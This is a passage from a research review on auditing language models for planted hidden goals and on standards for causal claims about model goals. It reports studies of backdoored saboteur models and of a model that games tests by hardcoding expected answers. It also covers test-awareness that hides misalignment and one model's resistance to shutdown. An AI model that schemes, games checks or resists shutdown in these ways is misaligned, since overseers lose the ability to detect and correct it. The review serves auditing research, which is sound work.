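The results depended heavily on how the behavior had been planted. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. On the first group, agents that had the model continue raw text, with varied inputs, succeeded 86.6% of the time, probably because those models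 had learned their behavior from raw text. A ranking of methods based on one kind of planted model could therefore be wrong for another.

Agents had two steering tools. The first used the difference between a model's activations for honest and dishonest replies. Models steered this way often confessed to misalignment they did not have, which sent the agents after false leads. The second used the difference between activations for openings that draw out confessions and for harmless openings, and it beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. The agents used both tools to make models reveal something. They did not test a claimed goal by predicting how steering would change a model's choices, so the results are not evidence about interventional prediction.

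### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by passing each tool's output directly to a language model. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

- Agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.
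- Tools can distract agents. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's ideas.
- Agents can fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder turned up features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents went on asking general questions about coding.

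The third cause matters most for claims about goals. Recognizing that evidence supports a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. A method that does badly at finding planted goals may still be good at testing a proposed goal, so researchers should score finding and testing separately.

Auditors also need to know how often a method finds goals that aren't there. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide their sabotage.

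### Checking the answer key

These scores mean little if a model doesn't have the behavior its makers meant to plant. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against two preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its behavior on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behavior more often than the unmodified Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

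Only seven of the 13 models passed. The failures included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them when they are wrong, promote themselves and favor Russia. If a method finds no special loyalty to Russia in that last model, the method may be right, because the model may not have the goal it was meant to have.

The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, so this failure rate doesn't apply to them directly. All 56 of those models showed their planted behavior more strongly than the unmodified Llama did, although this is a weaker test than the one Kane and colleagues used. Some of the planted behaviors are also meant to be subtle, and a real but slight bias could easily fail a 50% test.

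Training can also plant behaviors by accident. In an earlier version of AuditBench, a fault in the training data caused some models to write a fake user message after their replies. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

Even a reliable behavior may not come from a goal. One group of AuditBench models becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on, but these models may have no aim in doing so. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises a similar problem about beliefs. It reviewed seven families of openly available planted models and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly hiding. AuditBench had checked only behavior. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence for Marks and colleagues' model among the strongest, because its objective extended to the held-out biases.

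Cooney and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They gave the models tasks unlike those in training, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78% of cases. Researchers could test a planted loyalty in the same way, using tasks where the loyalty matters but nobody mentions it.

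Asking a model with a planted goal about its goals is a poor way to check them. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective, and it answered "yes". The version trained to please reward models also said "yes", so their answers did not distinguish them. The trained version then said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had planted.

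### Traces of the training

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

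These differences revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers used them to steer a model trained to favor cats, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cat coffee. An agent given such results and only five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

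Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training texts all share a theme, so a model can predict them better by keeping that theme active all the time. When they removed the difference from the trained models' activations, the models got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

A steering vector can thus bring out the planted subject without acting on a goal. A method that detects "something about cats" might also score well on a planted-goal test for reasons that would not apply to a goal formed during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This may partly explain why tools that had uncovered planted behaviors did not help predict the naturally occurring ones that CHIVE collected.

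Mixing unrelated text into the training documents weakens the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the documents' general subject. But mixing can also weaken the behavior the researchers meant to plant, as it did in one small Llama model, so they have to check for that behavior again afterwards.

### Retraining as a test

Kane and colleagues developed a method that comes closer to interventional prediction. They suspected that a model with a hidden behavior would need less training to show it openly than a model without it. They therefore trained a model on blatant examples of the behavior while letting only a small, random share of its trainable parameters change. They measured the result as

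R = (score after limited training) / (score after full training).

If limited training brings a model's score for sycophancy to 72 and full training brings it to 80, R is 0.9.

The first test of the method used five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten ways of interrogating the models failed to distinguish them from matched controls, which had been trained on the same kinds of prompts but always with the good answer. With limited training, all five learned their hidden behavior more readily than their controls did.

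The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models that passed screening from the unmodified Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters could change. The training examples for these models were related to the hidden behavior but not identical to it. To test the model that was skeptical of AI laws, for example, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

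They then tested a behavior that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the parameters could change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviors. Some behaviors may be harder to learn than others, so comparisons between a model and its matched control are stronger evidence than this comparison between behaviors.

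An investigator who uses this method must already have a behavior in mind. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or compared it with other auditing methods. A model might also learn a behavior quickly because it already has the habit, whether or not there is a goal behind that habit.

### Ranking methods by both scores

None of these studies tests whether predictive fit or interventional prediction is the better guide to a planted goal. Researchers could test this by applying several attribution methods to the same set of models with planted goals and expressing each method's claims in a common form, such as a probability for every goal on a list. They would then rank the methods separately by how well their claims predict the unchanged models' choices, how well they predict the effects of interventions, and how often they identify the planted goal.

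Suppose that five methods came out as follows, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Identifying the planted goal | Predictive fit | Interventional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of n methods:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For predictive fit the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 0.6. For interventional prediction they add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9. Interventional prediction looks like the better guide, but five methods are too few to be sure. A random ranking would reach 0.6 about 18% of the time and 0.9 about 4% of the time.

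The choice of planted goals matters as much as the number of methods. Some models should come in pairs that behave the same way in ordinary use. For example, one model could aim to please reward models while the other has only learned the same habits. If both read a report that reward models now penalize chocolate, the first should leave chocolate out of its recipes and the second should keep adding it, much as some rats kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. But a set of only such pairs would favor interventional prediction, so it should also include models whose goals show in ordinary choices. Training both models in a pair on texts about the same subject would make it harder for a method to succeed by reading the traces that training leaves.

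How researchers confirm the planted goals can also bias the result. Cooney and colleagues verified their models' hidden beliefs mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, and they discarded outputs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. They compared four lie detectors on the trained models, and the one that read this reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.50 to 0.65 for the others. They acknowledge that their selection of outputs partly explains its lead. For the same reason, researchers who confirm a planted goal by changing the model's situation should use different changes to score the forecasts.

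Researchers should count planted goals as well as models. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviors, so a method that happens to suit one behavior may do well on all four models that have it.

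## Standards for accepting a claim about a model's goals

Tests on planted goals can help researchers choose a method, but after using it on a particular model, they must still decide how strong a claim the results support. In 2026 three groups proposed standards for this kind of decision. The groups were addressing research on the internals or misbehavior of language models, but their proposals apply directly to claims about goals.

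### Three proposals

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector, sees the model pick harmless tasks more often, and claims to have found its preference for harmless tasks. Joshi and colleagues would first ask for the estimand, the exact quantity the experiment measures. Here it is the rise in how often the model picks the harmless task when the researcher adds the vector at a given layer and strength. They would also ask for the intervention class, the set of changes the researcher can make, such as adding any single vector at that layer, and the equivalence class, the set of all explanations the researcher can't tell apart using those changes. If the prompt told the model to be harmless, for example, the vector might make harmless tasks more appealing or might just make the model more obedient.

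Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. A person can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them.

Using their checklist, the researcher then places both the method and the claim on Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. If the claim is on a higher level than the method, the researcher must either run a stronger experiment or make a weaker claim. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of 53.5% could imply more than the method had shown. This figure is uncertain, because a language model did most of the annotation. When seven models repeated the work from fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also classify the wording "the model encodes X" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in their annotation guide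 but as a claim about association in their checklist.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on what researchers take for granted. An identification assumption is something that must be true for a result to support a causal claim. Economists are expected to state theirs, and Lin and Liu want the same from people who study the internals of models. They say a paper should

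- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim,
- name the strategy that supports the claim,
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them,
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it,
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They sum up their position as "validation is not identification". In the example, a large rise in harmless choices validates the vector as a way to change behavior. The rise is evidence of a preference only if the vector doesn't work some other way, such as by making the model misread the harmful tasks. The researcher could test that assumption by having the steered model summarize both tasks before it chooses.

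Lin and Liu looked at ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of their assumptions and four discussed none. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and also recorded no such section. This is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and the section would be in the main text. In their abstracts, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation result as causal support without stating the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

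Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguish three levels of evidence for claims that models deceive people, scheme or try to preserve themselves. These are closer to claims about goals.

- Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a specified setting.
- Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably has an effect that matters for safety, in conditions like those of real use.
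- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens. The cause can be inside the network, but it can also be a prompt or a training signal. Evidence that a model keeps pursuing an objective when its incentives change belongs here too.

On one view, a statement about what a model intends needs causal evidence, and researchers who lack it should only describe what the model does. How much evidence is needed also depends on its intended use. Behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model, and functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. Causal evidence is appropriate when a safety argument has to hold in unfamiliar conditions.

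Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments that show why controls matter. When they had language models rescore existing answers for misalignment, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how they treated borderline scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A researcher who claims that training on insecure code gave a model harmful goals should therefore show a larger effect than training on harmless preferences like these produces.

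The table compares what the proposals ask for.

| | Joshi and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Say what the experiment measures and leaves open | State the assumptions behind a causal claim | Match each claim to the right level of evidence |
| Rival explanations | List those that remain | Say what would count against each core assumption | List two to five beforehand, then test them |
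| Robustness | Vary prompts, random seeds and types of edit | Show what happens if an assumption fails | Test lookalike cases, related behaviors and general ability |
| Limits | Say where the result applies | Say how the conclusions would change | Report where the effect disappears or reverses |

Lin and Liu's proposal is the easiest to satisfy without good evidence, since a researcher can honestly disclose an implausible assumption. They acknowledge that sections disclosing assumptions could become a formality. Gupta and colleagues demand the most experiments, but they say their checklist isn't a universal threshold. None of the proposals specifies how accurate a forecast must be to justify accepting the claim behind it.

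### The pragmatic view

Other researchers would judge a finding mainly by whether it helps with a practical task. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal they can't yet test directly, such as catching a scheming model.

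One example is the testing of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. On the pragmatic view, the vector succeeded because it made the tests more informative, whether or not it matched the model's representation of being tested.

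Nanda and colleagues also describe a mistake of their own. For much of 2024 they worked on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activations. They learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

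In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a similar position. They want to evaluate research on model internals by the decisions it makes possible, though they don't expect every project to have an immediate use. A new way of controlling a model should beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in more than one setting, and leave unrelated behavior unchanged.

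Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy task can be misleading. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic lies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly endorses their approach, warns that the more people optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Joshi and colleagues make the related objection that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real one.

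The pragmatic view seems right for a company that only wants a better test or a working filter. Claims about goals need to meet a higher standard, because people use them to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. Still, both sides should accept a forecast of how an intervention will change a model's choices as a fair test. Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the aim is to understand something. Orgad and colleagues say that intervening on the right component should produce the predicted changes and leave unrelated behavior intact.

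### A graded protocol

The protocol below combines these proposals with lessons from the experiments on steering, editing and changing the situation. Nobody has tried it as a whole. It has four grades, and each includes the requirements of the grades above it in the table. An "edit" can be any intervention, including a new prompt or reward.

| Grade | Example of a claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
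| 1. The goal predicts behavior | "This model usually chooses harmless tasks over harmful ones." | Accurate predictions of new choices, and a list of other goals that fit equally well |
| 2. An edit changes behavior | "This edit makes the model choose harmless tasks less often." | A forecast of the direction, a larger effect than a matched control, opposite effects when the edit is reversed, and limited side effects |
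| 3. The edit works through the named goal | "It does so by weakening a preference for harmlessness." | Accurate forecasts of the size of many shifts, including choices that should stay the same, and tests of rival explanations |
| 4. The effect holds in new settings | "It would do so in long coding tasks too." | Equally accurate forecasts in those settings, without refitting |

Researchers should fix their forecasts, controls and criteria for success before running the edit. Sadeghi and Becker did this before measuring how well directions transfer between models. They counted a transfer as strong if the direction kept at least 80% of the performance of the target model's own direction, and as weak if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine of their 12 comparisons between probing and steering were inconclusive, and they reported them that way. Without the criteria, they could have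 presented a general tendency as a clear result.

At grade 2, the effect should grow with the strength of the edit and reverse when the edit is reversed. If a model chooses fewer harmless tasks whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector, the edit has probably just disturbed the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* shows one way to measure this. It finds the range of strengths over which the text stays usable, samples answers at five evenly spaced strengths within that range, and fits a straight line to the scores for each behavior.

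The same study, which covered 67 behaviors in three models, shows why researchers need to look for side effects. Steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Beating a random direction therefore shows that a vector has an effect, but not that the effect is limited to the intended behavior. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A vector that seems to make a model care more about its users might mostly make it write more, so a vector for longer answers would be a useful extra control.

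Steering a model toward one behavior can change another, and researchers can't rule this out by comparing the vectors for the two behaviors. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. These side effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

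Grade 3 requires more because a successful edit has many possible explanations. Hase and colleagues point out that success alone doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or was the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch found that optimized edits at random heads could work as well as training every head, so a researcher who has optimized an edit must compare it with one optimized equally hard elsewhere in the model. Both edits should have the same training data and the same limit on side effects.

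The forecasts of an edit's effects should also beat those of someone who has only read the model's ordinary conversations. Otherwise, a probe or a utility model has added nothing to the forecast. Reading transcripts can be a hard baseline to beat. None of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested improved on it, and Nanda and colleagues explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning and then rewording the prompt.

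A claim about a goal shouldn't lose its grade every time an edit fails, since the edit itself may be at fault. A failed edit should count against grades 2 to 4 only if

- the experiment had enough runs to detect the forecast shift, and
- the same procedure changed some other behavior in the same model.

Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Even a clear failure leaves grade 1 intact.

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector in Gemma largely meets grade 2, because it moved choices in both directions, unlike a random vector. It doesn't meet grade 3, because nobody has used it to forecast the size of the shifts across many choices, and because its effects on whole conversations suggest that it represents more than a task's appeal.

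### Scoring the forecasts

To forecast the size of a shift, the researcher first estimates the edit's strength on a few practice choices. If the edit moves one choice from 50% to 73%, for example, the logit formula implies that it should move another choice involving the same task from 20% to about 40%. The researcher writes down forecasts for the remaining choices before running the edit on them.

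For each choice, let p be the predicted shift, o the observed shift and c the shift that the control edit causes, all in percentage points. The score is the mean absolute gap,

error = average of |p − (o − c)|.

Subtracting c removes the part of the shift that a comparable edit would also have caused. The absolute value stops a forecast that is 20 points too high from canceling one that is 20 points too low. A lower score is better, and the minimum standard is to beat a forecast of no change, whose error is the average of |o − c|.

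The table gives an invented example with two attribution methods and one choice.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by the unedited model predicted correctly | 92% | 81% |
| Predicted shift | +40 | +25 |
| Observed shift | +9 | +26 |
| Control's shift | +4 | +4 |
| Observed shift minus control's | +5 | +22 |
| Error | 35 | 3 |
| Error when forecasting no change | 5 | 22 |

Method A predicts the unedited model's choices better than Method B, so it's the one to use for forecasting ordinary choices. But its forecast of the edit's effect is seven times as far off as a forecast of no change, while Method B's is nearly right. The score doesn't show why Method A's forecast failed. The attributed goal may be wrong, or it may be right and the edit poor. Method A's claim stays at grade 1 until the researcher finds out which.

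Small differences in the score can be due to chance. With 100 runs of the edit and 100 of the control, the difference between their shifts has a standard error of about 7 points. Method B's forecast therefore can't be distinguished from a perfect one, and Method A's edit may have had no effect. The comparison with no change still holds for both methods, because Method A's error is five times the standard error and Method B's edit shifted the choice by about three times the standard error.

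A real test would average over many choices, including some that should stay the same. Adding these can help detect an edit that changes too much, but it can also make a bad method look good. If Method A also correctly forecast no change in nine other choices, its average error would fall from 35 to 3.5. Forecasting no change in all ten would still do better, with an average error of 0.5. Researchers should report both averages, and give separate scores for the choices that should change if the claim is true.

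Evaluators should also check the forecasts against how much each choice usually shifts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behavior being measured and much less on the one being steered. Someone who knows which of a model's choices are easy to shift, but nothing about its goals, might therefore forecast sizes quite well. Direction is harder to predict, but the study's forecasts, which used only the unsteered model, were right about the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects.

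### Cost and caution

The protocol is affordable when the model answers each choice in one word. Suppose researchers test 20 choices with an edit and two controls, each at four strengths, and also run the unedited model. That makes 13 conditions, and 100 runs per choice in each condition gives 26,000 answers. The study of 67 behaviors used about 128,000 answers per model. But if each answer is an hour of work by an AI agent, few groups could pay for 26,000 of them. The others would have to test fewer choices and accept more uncertainty, or make a claim at a lower grade.

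Waiting for better evidence can also cause harm. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They reply that weak evidence can be enough to justify safeguards such as monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes it as strong. The same applies to the grades. If a model repeatedly sabotages its users' work, its developer should restrict it without waiting to learn whether it has a goal of causing harm.

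### Choosing the control

A method's score can depend heavily on the control. Suppose the control's shift of +4 in the example came from a random direction, and an edit optimized equally hard elsewhere in the network produces +20. Against this second control, Method B's edit has a net effect of only 6 points. The error of Method B's forecast rises to 19, while a forecast of no change would have had an error of 6.

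Both controls are legitimate, but they test different claims. The comparison with a random direction suggests that the edit does more than disturb the model. The comparison with the optimized edit suggests that the place the researcher chose to edit is not very special. The model might still prefer harmless tasks, and edits in many places might weaken that preference. But the researcher should stop claiming to have located the preference. The researcher also needs other evidence that the edit works through that preference, such as its effects on choices that involve the same goal but a different topic.

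Researchers should name the control before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they want. If they claim that a goal is located in a particular part of the model, they should report the score against both controls.

### Gaming the score

With enough freedom to adjust an edit, a researcher can make its effect match a forecast perfectly, whatever the model's goals are. For example, they could forecast a shift of 25 points and increase the edit's strength until the shift is 25 points. Training an edit to match many forecasts at once would take more work but would be no better as proof of the model's goals.

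The best protection is to finalize the edit before anyone sees the choices used for scoring. The researcher can adjust the edit's strength on the practice choices, and someone else can then write the real test. The researcher can also shuffle the utility scores among the tasks and repeat the procedure. The shuffled scores describe a goal the model doesn't have, so if they also lead to accurate forecasts, the test is too easy. Overly cautious forecasts are less of a problem. A researcher who always predicts a shift of 1 point will rarely be far off when edits have small effects, but will barely beat a forecast of no change when they have large ones.

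### Goals that no available edit can isolate

Some claims can't reach grade 3 with any amount of care. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for small edits, infinitely many steering vectors can have the same effect. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the output by about

αJv,

where J is a matrix that gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. If J ignores some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. For example, suppose the output depends only on the sum of two activations. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) then all raise it by 1, and nobody can tell from the output which of them is "the" preference.

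This does little harm to the protocol, because vectors with the same effect on every tested choice get the same score. The researcher can still be right about what the edit does, but can't claim that one particular vector is the model's preference. Because J depends on the prompt, two vectors with the same effect on one prompt may have different effects on another, so tests in new settings can rule out some of the candidates.

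Steering can't show which of two goals drives a model's choices if every edit that changes one also changes the other. For example, every edit that weakens a model's preference for harmless tasks might also weaken its wish for approval. The researcher might be able to separate the two by changing the situation, such as by offering the model harmless tasks that its user would disapprove of. If that doesn't work, the researcher should name both goals in the claim and say that the evidence can't separate them. This is enough for some purposes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding a group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires finding the right one. A developer who just wants fewer harmful choices could use an edit that weakens or strengthens both goals, provided its side effects are acceptable.
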